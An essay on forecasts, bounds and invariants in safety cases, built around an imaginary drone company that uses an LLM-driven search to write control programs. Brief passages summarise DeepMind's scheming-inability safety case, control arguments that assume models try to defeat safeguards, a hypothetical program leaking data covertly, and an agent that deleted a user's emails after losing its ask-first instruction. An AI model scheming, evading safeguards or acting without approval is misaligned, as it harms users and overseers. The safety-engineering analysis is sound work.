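# Forecasting, Bounding and Invariant Guarantees: Kinds of Predictability in Safety Arguments

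## Four kinds of prediction and a system built to surprise

In the engineering of software and machines, predictability is how well people can know in advance what a system will do. A safety argument is a structured case, based on evidence and stated assumptions, that a system's risk is acceptable in a given use. Every such argument depends on some knowledge of what the system will do. An engineer may know exactly which output comes next, or only that every output stays within certain limits. She may know that some property remains true after each step, or how often a kind of failure occurs. For a traffic light she usually knows all of these. She may know only some of them for a system built to produce outputs nobody thought of beforehand, such as a program that searches for new programs, proofs or designs.

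An imaginary company delivers parcels by drone and uses a search system to write the drones' control programs. Several times a second, a control program reads the drone's position, velocity, battery charge and distance to the nearest obstacle, and returns a velocity command. The search system keeps an archive of twenty such programs. In each round, a language model reads a few of them, along with reports of how they flew, and writes a new one. A simulator flies the new program over hundreds of routes and scores it for speed, energy use and collisions. If it scores higher than the weakest program in the archive, it replaces that program. Every evening the company loads the top-scoring program onto its drones. Nobody at the company can predict which program the next round will produce, and if an engineer could, the company would have little need for the search.

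Systems like this exist on a smaller scale. In *Code Evolution for Control*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2026) evolved Python programs that land a simulated spacecraft. Their system held ten candidates, scored each by its average reward over ten episodes, and asked the language model GPT-4o to revise the better ones. The best program is 59 lines long. It fires the main engine when the craft falls faster than 1.0 (in the simulator's units) at high altitude, 0.5 in the middle band and 0.2 near the ground, and anyone can read those thresholds in the code. It succeeded in 70% of episodes, against 60% for a neural network that they trained with a standard reinforcement learning method. If those rates, like the scores, come from ten episodes each, the difference is one landing. The spread between runs matters more for predictability, because it shows that a program can be easy to read once it exists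 and still be very hard to predict beforehand. Runs that differed only in their random seed took different paths, and at a budget of about 45 calls to the language model, the best search strategy reached an average reward of 66.6, give or take 56.1.

*LEMCA* (Krishna, Pacelli and Jayaraman, 2026) describes a system closer to the drone. Its search rewrites programs that switch a robot between modes of operation. One task was to steer a disc-shaped robot across a plane among fixed and moving obstacles. The researchers supplied a menu of sensor and planner settings, and the search produced a "cruise" mode for open ground, an "alert" mode that steers actively once an obstacle is near, and a "panic" mode that uses the most computation when a collision threatens.

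### Process, state, output and harm

The *generating process* is the whole procedure that produces outputs. It consists of its code, its current state and the rule by which the state changes. For the drone company, it includes the language model, the simulator, the scoring rule and the archive. The *state* after t rounds, sₜ, is everything that can change between rounds and affects what follows. Here, this is the archive with its scores and the position of the random number generator. S₀ is the set of allowed starting states, and T(s, s′) means that the process can move from state s to state s′ in one step.

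An *output* yₜ is one thing the process makes, here the program from round t. Once on a drone, that program is itself a small generating process whose outputs are velocity commands. When two people argue about whether "the system" is predictable, often one is talking about the programs and the other about the commands.

A *harm function* h(y, e) ≥ 0 measures how much harm an output y does in a setting e. The setting matters because the same program may be harmless over a field and dangerous over a playground. *Position* (Sheth, Wehner and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler version that depends only on the output, and defines the risk of a future output as its expected harm given what an observer knows today. Let H be the set of outcomes (each an output together with its setting) that do more harm than the company will tolerate.

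### Four claims and what would refute them

| Kind of claim | In words | Logical form | For the drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output prediction | The next output is y | yₜ₊₁ = y | The next program will be the current best one with its braking distance raised from 6 to 8 metres |
| Bound | Every output lies in B | ∀t: yₜ ∈ B | No program that the search writes ever commands more than 12 metres per second, whatever the sensors read |
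| Invariant | Property I holds at the start and each step preserves it | s ∈ S₀ ⇒ I(s); and I(s) ∧ T(s, s′) ⇒ I(s′) | Every program in the archive calls the height limiter, a fixed routine that blocks any climb above 120 metres |
| Statistical forecast | The chance of an outcome in H is at most p, with confidence c | Pr(outcome ∈ H) ≤ p, at confidence c | A delivery with tonight's program ends in a collision at most once in 1,000 times, with 95% confidence |

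The next round shows whether an output prediction was right. The prediction is wrong if the new program differs from it by even one line. Forecasters usually assign probabilities to possible programs instead, and score the forecast by the probability it gave to the program that appeared.

One counterexample is enough to disprove a bound, such as a program that commands 12.1 metres per second at one sensor reading, but no number of well-behaved programs proves it. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) formalises this asymmetry. It calls a requirement on a program's execution a safety property if every violation has an identifiable point at which an observer can recognise it and after which nothing can undo it. "Safety" is a technical term here, and the violation may be a crash or a queue that serves customers out of order. A liveness property requires that something good eventually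 happens. An example is "The search will sooner or later find a program that can fly in a gale", which no finite record of failures can refute.

Two things can refute the invariant: an allowed starting archive in which some program lacks the call to the limiter, and a counterexample to induction. The second term comes from model checking, which verifies a system against a property by exploring the system's possible states. *CIll* (Su, Bu and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a state that has the property but can move in one step to a state that lacks it. For example, suppose the search made new programs only by joining the first half of one program to the second half of another, and the archive held two programs, P and Q. If P calls the limiter only in its second half and Q only in its first, both programs call it, so the property holds. But joining the first half of P to the second half of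 Q gives a program that never calls the limiter.

That archive refutes the claim even if the process never reaches it. If all twenty starting programs call the limiter in their last line, splicing can never produce P and Q. The property then holds in every archive the process can reach, but it still fails the test because it does not by itself guarantee that it will hold after the next step. The stronger property "every program calls the limiter in its last line" passes. It holds at the start, and splicing preserves it because the new program's last line always comes from a program that had the call there. Su and colleagues use "invariant" for any property that is true of all reachable states, and "inductive invariant" for one that passes both tests. From here on, "invariant" means an inductive invariant. A language model that may rewrite any line will break even the stronger property as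 soon as it drops the last line, unless something checks each new program before it enters the archive.

An invariant, which concerns states, can be used to prove a bound, which concerns outputs. *Simplifying Safety Proofs with Forward-Backward Reasoning and Prophecy* (Frenkel, McMillan and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual method, which is to find an invariant that rules out the bad outcome. If a property holds initially and every step preserves it, it holds in every reachable state, so the bad outcome never happens. If every program in the archive calls the limiter, and the limiter works, then no drone that flies one of those programs climbs above 120 metres on command. However, a bound may be true even if nobody has found an invariant that proves it.

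A single observation cannot refute a statistical forecast. One or two collisions tomorrow would be compatible with a rate of 1 in 1,000. Ten collisions in 3,000 flights would be hard to reconcile with that rate, because if flights fail independently of one another, ten or more would occur in only about 0.1% of such runs. The confidence c describes the method that produced the figure. If someone applied the method to many fresh sets of test flights, the upper limit it gave would be correct at least a fraction c of the time. Krishna and colleagues report safety this way, as collision rates over 1,000 simulated episodes.

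The drone forecast also covers only tonight's program. Sheth and colleagues describe the general problem in terms of their risk measure. Given what the observer knows at time t, one output may fall under the acceptable threshold while a later output of the same process exceeds it, so a certificate for the first does not carry over to the second. The bound and the invariant in the table apply to every round, so a proof of either would remain valid as long as the process still matched the one the proof describes.

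### Open-endedness

Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, turned the idea of a system that keeps surprising people into a definition. The system produces a sequence of artifacts, which is their word for outputs. An observer watches the sequence and keeps a statistical model of it. Write ℓ(t, T) for the observer's loss, the size of the error, when a model based on the artifacts up to time t predicts the artifact at a later time T. The system shows *novelty* if

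∀t, ∀T > t, ∃T′ > T: E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)].

Freeze the observer's model at any moment, and after every artifact there comes some later one that the frozen model predicts worse. The system is *learnable* if

∀T, ∀t < t′ < T: E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)],

so that a longer history always lowers the expected loss on a given artifact. A system is open-ended, for that observer, if it has both properties. An engineer who studied the drone archive in March and then stopped looking would meet programs in June that baffle her more than anything from April did. A colleague who kept reading through May would predict the June programs better than she does, though perhaps still badly.

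Hughes and colleagues test the definition on a television that shows random noise. Once the observer has learned the distribution of the noise, later frames are no harder to predict than earlier ones, so the television is no longer novel. A television that switches to an arbitrary new distribution with every channel change keeps surprising the observer, but it is not learnable because earlier channels don't help predict the next one. The observer must also fix the loss in advance, without knowledge of the system. Otherwise, the observer could make any system count as open-ended by ignoring its artifacts and substituting their own.

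Whether a system counts as open-ended also depends on the observer's time horizon. AdA, an agent that DeepMind researchers trained on a vast range of simulated tasks, stopped showing much novelty after about a month of training, so Hughes and colleagues consider it open-ended only for time horizons of up to a month. The drone search would probably stop producing much novelty too, because it has only one scoring rule and one kind of aircraft.

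Zhu and Van Roy (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, object that an agent can produce novel and learnable policies forever without getting any better. They work with bandits, environments in which an agent repeatedly picks an action and collects a noisy reward. They call a bandit open-ended if some agent can keep raising its rewards so that the information about the environment needed to earn them grows in proportion to time. A bandit with n actions never qualifies, because identifying one action takes at most log n of information. The objection is fair if the question is whether a system keeps improving. The older definition is more useful for asking what people can predict, because it consists only of statements about prediction loss.

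In that definition, the observer predicts the artifact. Neither inequality includes a set B, a property I or a class of harmful outcomes H. Sheth and colleagues nevertheless argue from the novelty condition that open-ended systems limit people's ability to anticipate harm. This follows only if harm depends on the features the observer cannot predict, and it may not. For example, every line of a program except the last could surprise the observer, while the last line still calls the height limiter.

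Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, had already asked whether and how anyone can constrain an open-ended search so that its products are safe. They gave reasons to doubt that it can be done. Such searches are path-dependent and sometimes chaotic, and the starting conditions are so far from the eventual products that the effects of even a small change are hard to trace. The designer works indirectly, setting incentives and surroundings much as the regulator of an economy does. But they also suggested that open-ended searches may have higher-level regularities that people could predict and use. In their examples from biology, breeders produced tame foxes in about thirty generations, but the cane toads that people released in Australia to control a pest did great ecological damage and failed to control the pest. They offered few confident recommendations.

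One of their proposed experiments was to run a search for a fixed time, fork it into copies with different random seeds, and measure how far the copies drift apart. If the forks of the drone search ended with entirely different programs, that would rule out output prediction. All of those programs might still keep below 12 metres per second, and the company could check this across the forks as easily as it could compare their code. If they all did, that would be evidence for a bound, though well short of proof.

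Ecoffet and colleagues also considered the behaviours a search tries along the way, as well as those it releases. They suggested a benchmark called "selective discovery", in which a search must find as many new behaviours as it can without ever evaluating one that crashes into a wall. While the drone company tests in a simulator, a crash does no damage. Once it tests on real aircraft, the bound has to cover every program that flies, and the company has to establish it before the flight that would show whether the program is safe.

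## What a safety argument needs to know in advance

Before the drone company flies a new program over a town, it has to persuade someone, perhaps a regulator or its own board, that the flight is safe enough. In many industries, companies do this with a *safety case*, which is a written safety argument. The British nuclear industry formally adopted safety cases in 1965, according to Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind now include them in their safety policies. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, stress that a safety case is about outcomes. If a developer shows that the design follows a standard or that engineers ran the best available tests, she also has to explain why that makes the system safe enough, and readers should assume the system is unsafe until the explanation convinces them.

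### From hazard to evidence

A safety argument starts with hazards. Feakins and colleagues take their vocabulary from an international standard, in which a *hazard* is a potential source of harm, a *hazardous event* is an event that can cause harm, and *risk* combines the probability of harm with its severity. Each delivery drone stores a record of its positions, which shows which households receive parcels and when. That record is a hazard, and a control program sending it to a burglar would be a hazardous event.

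The engineer then states a top claim about the hazard and breaks it into smaller claims that she can support. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, reviewed 112 studies and describe the usual parts. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, evidence is something like a test result that establishes a fact, and an argument is the reasoning that connects them. A small case for the drones might look like this:

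- **Top claim:** No control program passes position records to anyone outside the company.
- **Sub-claim 1:** No control program can open a network connection. *Evidence:* the wiring of the flight computer, and a log of testers' failed attempts to connect from it.
- **Sub-claim 2:** Nobody outside the company can read the files that a control program leaves on the drone. *Evidence:* the encryption design, and an audit of who holds the keys.
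- **Argument:** Data can leave the drone only through a connection or a file.
- **Assumption:** No mechanic connects the flight computer to the drone's radio during a repair.

The argument does not rule out a third route. A program could encode the record in small movements of the drone, which anyone with a camera could read from the ground. Safety engineers call such a reason for doubt a *defeater*. The company must answer it, narrow the top claim to data that leaves over a network, or judge that the two-route picture, though strictly false, is good enough for this decision. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, call such a simplification a "felicitous falsehood", a term from the philosopher Catherine Elgin, and ask developers to list and justify each one.

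A common mistake is to leave out the argument that connects the evidence to the claim. Feakins and colleagues point to a published template that places evidence directly beneath the claim that an AI system poses no risk of novel cyberattack. They also object to safety cases that consist mainly of tests on the finished system. They argue that aircraft engines are safe because of engineering decisions throughout their development, and that testing is only one step among many.

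*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines the safety case that Google DeepMind wrote for its language model Gemini 2.5 Pro. The top claim is that the model cannot cause severe harm by *scheming*, which means covertly pursuing aims that its developers did not intend. DeepMind supports this with two sub-claims. The first is that to cause such harm, a model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and situational awareness, roughly an understanding of its own circumstances. The second is that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of the two, as its results on test tasks suggest. If both sub-claims are true, the top claim follows, even though neither predicts the model's exact words.

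The reviewers' first complaints were about scope. DeepMind had not defined "severe harm", so they set their own threshold of losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from one incident. They also could not tell whether "internal deployment" meant a few research teams or all of Google, with about 185,000 employees. In the notation of harm functions, the case lacked a threshold for h and a description of the setting e, both of which are needed to determine which outcomes belong to H, the set of intolerable outcomes.

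### Uncertainty about outputs and uncertainty about harm

Lee and colleagues write that classical safety cases "depend on predictability", by which they mean that the same inputs produce the same outputs and that engineers understand how the components behave. Generative AI is much less predictable in both respects. But the small case above would be just as strong if nobody had any idea what the next control program would look like, because it requires predictions about harm, which depends on both the output and its setting.

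Information theory puts numbers on the difference. The *entropy* of an uncertain quantity Y is its average surprise, measured in bits:

H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y).

(This H, with brackets, is a different thing from the set H.) A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin with two heads has none. Let Y be the next program, and hold the setting fixed, so that harm is a function h(Y) of the program alone. Then

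H(h(Y)) ≤ H(Y).

*H(X) vs. H(f(X))* (Cicalese, Gargano and Vaccaro, 2017) states this as a well-known fact about any function of a finite random variable, with equality only if the function is one-to-one. Because the program determines its harm, the harm adds no further uncertainty, and H(Y) = H(h(Y)) + H(Y | h(Y)). The last term is the uncertainty about the program that remains once its harm is known. It is never negative, so H(h(Y)) is at most H(Y).

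The gap between the two sides can be large. Suppose the search is equally likely to produce any of 2⁴⁰ programs, about 1.1 trillion. Each has probability 2⁻⁴⁰, so H(Y) = 40 bits. Now suppose that all of them run on a computer without network access, and that the hazard is the narrowed one, sending data out over a network. Let h(y) be 1 if program y does this and 0 if it does not. Then h(y) = 0 for all 2⁴⁰ programs, so H(h(Y)) = 0. The company has no uncertainty about this harm, even though it is as uncertain as it could be about which of these programs comes next. It may still be very uncertain about collisions, which need a different harm function.

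A safety argument has to show that harm is low or rare, as well as predictable, because low entropy does not guarantee safety. If every program leaked data, H(h(Y)) would also be zero. If one program in 1,024 leaked, the entropy would be only about 0.011 bits, but a company that loaded a new random program every evening would have a 30% chance of at least one leak within a year.

Sometimes the harm depends on the part of the output that nobody can foresee. One example in *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) is a marketing speech that a language model writes from an outline. The client wants the speech to be original, even surprising, but also wants to know beforehand that it will contain nothing offensive. These wishes are compatible, but offensiveness depends on the words, and no physical limit on the system rules it out, so the client needs either a forecast or a check on the finished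 speech.

The harm can be uncertain even when the output is certain. Suppose every control program responds to the loss of its satellite signal with the same command, to descend at 1 metre per second and land. Then H(Y) = 0. If half of the signal losses happen over a meadow and half over a motorway, the harm is still uncertain by 1 bit. This does not contradict the inequality, because the setting E now varies as well. The general form is H(h(Y, E)) ≤ H(Y, E) ≤ H(Y) + H(E), and here all the uncertainty comes from E. An engineer who knows every line of the code would still need to find out where the drones lose their signal before she could make a safety argument.

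### From novelty to risk

Sheth and colleagues reach a much more pessimistic conclusion about open-ended systems, which they call "intrinsically unpredictable". Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. If an observer stops learning at time t, there will always be later outputs that she predicts worse than earlier ones.
2. A worse prediction means that she gave the actual output a lower probability.
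3. So at time t she cannot tell whether later outputs will be safe.

The first step is true by definition because it restates the novelty condition, but that condition only requires the loss to keep rising, by any amount. Suppose an observer who has seen t outputs has an expected loss of 5 + 1/t − 1/T bits on output T. The loss rises with T and falls with t, so it satisfies both conditions for open-endedness, but it never reaches 6 bits. The novelty condition also describes an observer who has stopped watching, whereas a safety team would normally keep watching and learning.

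The second step contains a small mathematical error. Sheth and colleagues assume that whenever one output has a lower loss than another, it had the higher probability, and they conclude that the same ordering holds for averages, which it need not. Suppose the observer considers two programs equally likely on Monday. Her expected loss is 1 bit, and she gives the actual program a probability of 1/2. On Tuesday she puts 1,023/1,024 on one program, which in fact appears three times out of four, and the rest on another, which appears otherwise. Her expected loss rises to about 2.5 bits, but the average probability she gives the actual program also rises, to about 0.75. The argument can avoid this error by keeping its conclusion in terms of expected loss, which measures unpredictability well enough.

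The third step is where the argument fails. Write Mₜ for the observer's predictive model at time t. The risk measure that Sheth and colleagues use for a future output A is then

Rₜ(A) = E[h(A) | Mₜ] = Σₐ Pₜ(a) h(a).

Here Pₜ(a) is the probability that the model gives to output a. Novelty concerns only these probabilities. If h(a) is zero for every output that the observer thinks possible, the sum is zero however thinly she spreads the probability, as with the 2⁴⁰ programs. So the argument also needs the premise that harm depends on the unpredictable features strongly enough to push Rₜ above the acceptable threshold for some later output. That is often plausible, but someone has to show it for each system and hazard. Sheth and colleagues come close to conceding this when they note that a similar condition, for a later loss of alignment with human values, does not follow from novelty and learnability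 alone.

Their observer is also oddly limited, because her model Mₜ is a function of the outputs she has seen so far, and the argument uses no knowledge of the process that produces them. An engineer can learn that the flight computer has no network connection by inspecting it, without reading old programs. One could give the observer such knowledge as a prior belief, but then the inference from novelty to risk would fail for the hazards that the knowledge rules out.

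The incident that Sheth and colleagues use as an illustration fits this diagnosis. An agent running on OpenClaw, software that lets an AI model act on a user's accounts, had instructions to ask before acting. When the agent's working memory filled up, the software compressed it and dropped the instruction, and the agent began deleting the user's emails, which is hardly a novel output. The user relied on the instruction being in memory at every step, and compression did not preserve that property.

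A good reply on behalf of Sheth and colleagues is that the argument so far assumes someone knows the harm function, and for a new kind of product, perhaps nobody does. They say that open-ended systems go beyond earlier design specifications, which makes it hard to list failures in advance. Their example is a stream of scientific discoveries, some of which might help someone make a dangerous biological agent. Hughes and colleagues likewise warn that novel artifacts could harm the institutions through which people cooperate, and that society has to think ahead about how. A chemist may know the position of every atom in a new molecule and still not know whether it is poisonous. In that case H(Y) is zero and the uncertainty lies in h itself, so the inequality gives no reassurance.

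The reply has some force even for the drones. Suppose the search finds a program that saves energy by flying a drone close along the sheltered side of apartment blocks, with its camera a few metres from people's windows. The drone stays within every speed and height limit and hits nothing. The company never listed invasion of privacy as a harm, so no sub-claim covers it.

The reply applies to hazards that people can describe without describing the product. "Data leaves over a network" means the same thing even for a new kind of program, so novelty is a weak objection to a safety argument about hazards like this. Novelty is a strong objection when the hazard is "the discovery helps someone make a weapon", because the harm depends on what the discovery is and what readers can do with it. Limiting the system's own actions won't resolve the objection for such hazards as long as the product is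 information that people want to read and use.

### What each type of argument requires

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts the safety arguments that developers could make for advanced AI into types, which differ in what someone has to know in advance. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute later built on this scheme.

An *inability* argument holds that the system cannot cause the harm in any realistic setting. It requires a bound on harm that covers everything the system might do, but no prediction of individual outputs. In Clymer and colleagues' version, testers list the ways an unrestricted system or its users could cause a catastrophe, then design easier tasks that anything capable of those strategies could do. The developer shows that the system fails these tasks even after being trained to do them. The developer must also argue that the testers are about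 as inventive as real attackers, and that the inability will last as long as the system is in use. The reviewers of DeepMind's case worried about how long the inability would last, because situational awareness makes AI products more useful and developers are working to increase it. Inability that comes from the system's surroundings, such as a missing network connection, doesn't weaken as the model improves, provided that the model can't change those surroundings.

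With a *control* argument, the developer concedes that the system could cause harm and claims that safeguards prevent it. If g(y) is what remains of output y after the safeguards act on it, the argument requires h(g(y), e) to be acceptably low for every possible output y and every setting e in which the company uses the system. That includes outputs designed to get past g, since Clymer and colleagues assume that some models and users will pursue their best available strategy for causing a catastrophe. The developer therefore needs to know the safeguards thoroughly, but she can make the argument while knowing very little about the next output. If she relies on several barriers, she also needs to know that they fail independently. Two barriers that each fail once in 1,000 times will both fail once in a million times if their failures are unrelated, but once in 1,000 times if the same fault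 disables both.

Safeguards also have to act in time. Barrett and colleagues work through the case of RobotCorp, an imaginary company that wants an AI coding agent to write software for robots that work beside people. RobotCorp might plan to shut the agent down if it misbehaves, but a shutdown would not change the code already in robots the company has shipped.

A developer may instead argue that failures are *rare enough*. This requires a statistical forecast and a threshold to compare it with. Buhl and colleagues give an illustrative threshold of one chance in ten million per year of an event that kills at least 1,000 people, while Clymer and colleagues mention 0.1% per period of deployment for a catastrophe. The forecast has to describe the conditions of use. Clymer and colleagues note that it may not, either because conditions change after testing or because some inputs are too rare to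 appear in tests but common enough to appear in use. A fault that occurs once in a million flights has about a 90% chance of not appearing in 100,000 test flights, but would occur about ten times in ten million delivery flights. Some developers avoid absolute thresholds and argue that a system is no worse than an existing one. Lee and colleagues found that such claims often don't say whether anyone ever showed the existing system to be safe.

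*Human approval* moves the prediction to a later moment. The output already exists when someone is asked to approve it, but that person still has to predict what it will do where it will be used, before it takes effect. Sheth and colleagues doubt that people can do this for large numbers of complex outputs, and *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* cites warnings that a human in the loop can create a "false sense of security". DeepMind's case had assumed that humans under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. The reviewers answered with two counterexamples, both software changes that companies had accepted in the ordinary way. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, and in August 2012 an erroneous code release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and cost over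 $460 million.

What must be known in advance also depends on what the reviewer approves. A drone's control program issues several commands per second, too many for her to approve one at a time. She could instead approve one program each evening, but that program will then issue hundreds of thousands of commands in situations she has not seen. To approve it responsibly, she needs a bound on those commands or a forecast of how often they cause harm, though only for that program.

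## Predicting the individual output or its success

An output prediction is the most demanding of the four kinds of claim, and most of the drone company's hazards don't require one. The company can still predict the outputs of some parts of its system. For other parts, it can sometimes predict whether an output will be good without knowing what the output will be.

### Replay

A program is deterministic if the same starting state and the same inputs always lead to the same outputs. Anyone can find out what such a program will do by running a copy first. The drones' control programs are deterministic, so an engineer can feed tonight's program the sensor readings that a drone recorded last Tuesday and see which command it would have issued in response to each one. She also needs the simulator to see a whole flight, because different commands would have taken the drone to different places and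 produced different readings. The simulation still doesn't predict tomorrow's commands, because she doesn't know what tomorrow's gusts will be. But she can usually estimate the next second or two of readings well enough to predict the next few commands.

The search is harder to replay because it contains a language model, which writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At a setting called temperature zero, the model always takes the token with the highest score, so the same prompt should produce the same text, but on a shared server it often doesn't. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that 1,000 runs of one prompt at temperature zero produced 80 different texts. According to *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026), all of them agreed for the first 102 tokens and diverged at the 103rd.

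The texts differed because servers process requests in batches. Computers round the results of additions, so a long sum depends slightly on the order of its terms, which depends on the size of the batch. When two tokens have almost equal scores, a rounding difference can change which one is chosen, and the rest of the text may then differ too. The researchers rewrote the arithmetic so that batch size no longer mattered, and all 1,000 texts came out identical. This reduced the server's throughput by about 61.5% at first and by about 34% after another team improved the method, according to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026).

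The drone company has cheaper options. It can run the model on its own machine, one request at a time with a fixed random seed, a set-up that replayed exactly in *Causal Agent Replay* (2026). Or it can record each reply from the model and use the recorded replies as inputs when it reruns everything else. An exact replay may still fail if the graphics processor or software version changes. Even a perfect replay of the search only reproduces a program that the first run already found, so an engineer can use it to investigate where a bad program came from, but not to predict what the search will discover next.

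### Surrogates

A surrogate is a model that imitates another model but needs less computation. *How a shared state is described determines whether AI agents synchronize* (2026) studied groups of 17 language-model agents, each of which chose at every step to fall back, stay or advance. A run of 100 steps took 1,700 calls to the language model. The surrogate instead predicted the probabilities of the three choices from a few numbers describing the other agents' positions. One version correctly predicted that an agent would stay when the others were spread out symmetrically, but wrongly predicted the same in the lopsided arrangements that real groups reached, where the language model moved. The researchers corrected this error and froze the surrogate before testing it on 44 new runs. A drone company that trained a surrogate on tidy test cases would risk the same error, because a control program's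 own commands determine which situations it encounters.

Fujikawa, Tamura and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Behavior Maps*, compared agents without running each of them. They took 500 recorded episodes from a simulated household and computed the probability that each of 100 language models assigned to the recorded actions. Models that assigned similar probabilities tended to act alike when run. The success rates of the models with the most similar probabilities also predicted a model's own rate. The correlation between predicted and actual rates was 0.88, against 0.63 for predictions from model size. The method did badly on a set of web-page tasks, where the correlation was 0.28, against 0.64 for size. The paper's mathematical guarantees cover only agents that behave almost identically, so they would be more useful for comparing two successive versions of a program than two unrelated programs.

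Greater capability does not always make behaviour harder to predict. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026), researchers inferred a model's beliefs from some of its responses and used those beliefs to predict its other responses. More capable models were more coherent across settings, so the researchers needed less information about each setting to make accurate predictions.

An exact surrogate for the drone search would make the search unnecessary. But people may be able to predict a good result without predicting the steps to it. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* points out that people could expect the chess computer Deep Blue to win without knowing its moves, and that anyone who could predict those moves could have played as well as it did.

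### Predicting whether the output will be good

*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* formalizes this weaker kind of prediction. A *base system* s receives a task i from a user u and produces an output. A *validity indicator* V measures something people care about in the result, such as whether a parcel arrives without a collision (1 if it does, 0 if not). A second predictor, separate from the base system's own task, estimates the probability distribution p̂(V | i, s, u). It may use information the base system doesn't have, such as how other systems performed on the same task, and it doesn't have to model the output.

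In the simplest case, where past tasks don't affect later ones, the unpredictability of the system is

Q = min E[S(p̂(V | i, s, u), v)], over all p̂ in F_b.

Here v is the actual result, and F_b is the family of predictors that someone could build within a budget b of data, computing power and other resources. S is a penalty whose average is lowest when the stated probabilities match the true ones. One example is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability of success and the result.

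The main example is six imaginary systems, A to F, that drive cars on roads that vary in how winding and foggy they are. Each has an average validity of 62.5%. System A's failures depend on how winding the road is, system B's on how thick the fog is, and those of C and D on both. The failures of E and F follow either no pattern or one that no simple formula captures.

Suppose for simplicity that every trip either succeeds or fails. A forecaster who knows only the average will always give a 62.5% chance of success, and her expected Brier score will be 0.625 × 0.375, or about 0.23. If A fails on every road more winding than a certain limit and on no others, a forecaster who looks at the map can reduce her score to zero. For F, she may never do better than 0.23. The two systems fail equally often, but A's passengers can avoid its failures by taking the train when the road is too winding.

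Predictability therefore depends on the available predictors as well as on the system. Someone with better data may find the pattern in E. Some unpredictability may remain whatever the budget. For example, if success is truly random, with a probability of 0.7 each time, the best possible Brier score is 0.21. A low Q, like low entropy, does not guarantee safety, because a car that always crashes has a Q of zero. A company also needs to know the *validity envelope*, the largest range of conditions in which the system succeeds often enough and the predictor is accurate enough. It can then refuse to operate the system outside that range.

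In an early experiment with GPT-3 models that reformatted data, researchers trained a small predictor and rejected any task to which it gave less than a 1% chance of success. This avoided 46% of the failures and lost 1.5% of the correct answers. The success rate was 69.2% on the remaining tasks, compared with 55.2% on all tasks.

### How accurate the newest predictors are

Most studies evaluate predictors of success by AUROC, the probability that the predictor rates a randomly chosen failure as riskier than a randomly chosen success. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect predictor scores 1.

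Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, had a language model grade 16,108 test questions on 18 scales, such as how much logical reasoning or scientific knowledge they demand. A nineteenth number measured how hard each answer was to guess. They used only these numbers to predict which questions each of 15 language models would get right. The average AUROC was 0.84 on familiar kinds of task, 0.81 on tasks withheld from training and 0.75 on whole benchmarks withheld from training. Another predictor, which used numerical summaries of the questions' wording, fell from 0.81 to 0.48, slightly worse than guessing, so a predictor that works well on familiar tasks can fail on new ones.

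For coding agents, Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, adapted a formula from the theory of school examinations:

P(success) = σ(θₘ + θₛ − βⱼ), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

θₘ is the ability of the language model, θₛ is the contribution of the software that gives the model its tools, and βⱼ is the difficulty of the task. To estimate the difficulty of a new task, they used its description, the existing code, the tests and a correct solution. AUROC was between 0.76 and 0.84 on new tasks from four familiar benchmarks, and at best 0.70 and 0.74 on two benchmarks that they withheld completely. The drone company could not copy the method in full, because it has no correct solution to a problem it is asking the search to solve. With the task description alone, the scores on the familiar benchmarks ranged from 0.71 to 0.79.

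In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) predicted a model's success on mathematics problems from its internal activations before it wrote anything. Raising the model's reasoning effort from low to high increased its success rate from 86.6% to 92.0%, but made its failures harder to predict with a linear method, whose AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.64. A non-linear predictor recovered most of the loss, with an AUROC of 0.76.

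The easiest way to predict whether a model will succeed at a task is to ask it. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) found that every model tested was overconfident, though most were better than chance at distinguishing tasks they would solve from tasks they would fail. The Claude Sonnet models in the study became more overconfident as they worked through long coding tasks.

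Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026) show in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* that a predictor can score well without distinguishing successful from failed runs of the same task, an important criticism that applies to many results of this kind. They describe an agent that attempted two programming tasks ten times each, solving one nine times and the other once. A predictor that gives every run its task's failure rate scores an AUROC of 0.90 over the 20 runs, even though it makes the same prediction for every run of a task. In the large datasets they examined, more than 99.93% of the comparisons behind the usual AUROC were between runs that differed in task or model. Predicting from each task's failure rate alone gave an AUROC of up to 0.945.

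Early predictions were poor when the comparison was limited to runs of the same task by the same model. For a group of older Llama models, AUROC was 0.52 after two turns and 0.65 after twenty. For a stronger coding model, it stayed at about 0.50 throughout. Stopping bad runs early would have solved more tasks with the same amount of computing only if the AUROC had reached roughly 0.84 to 0.93.

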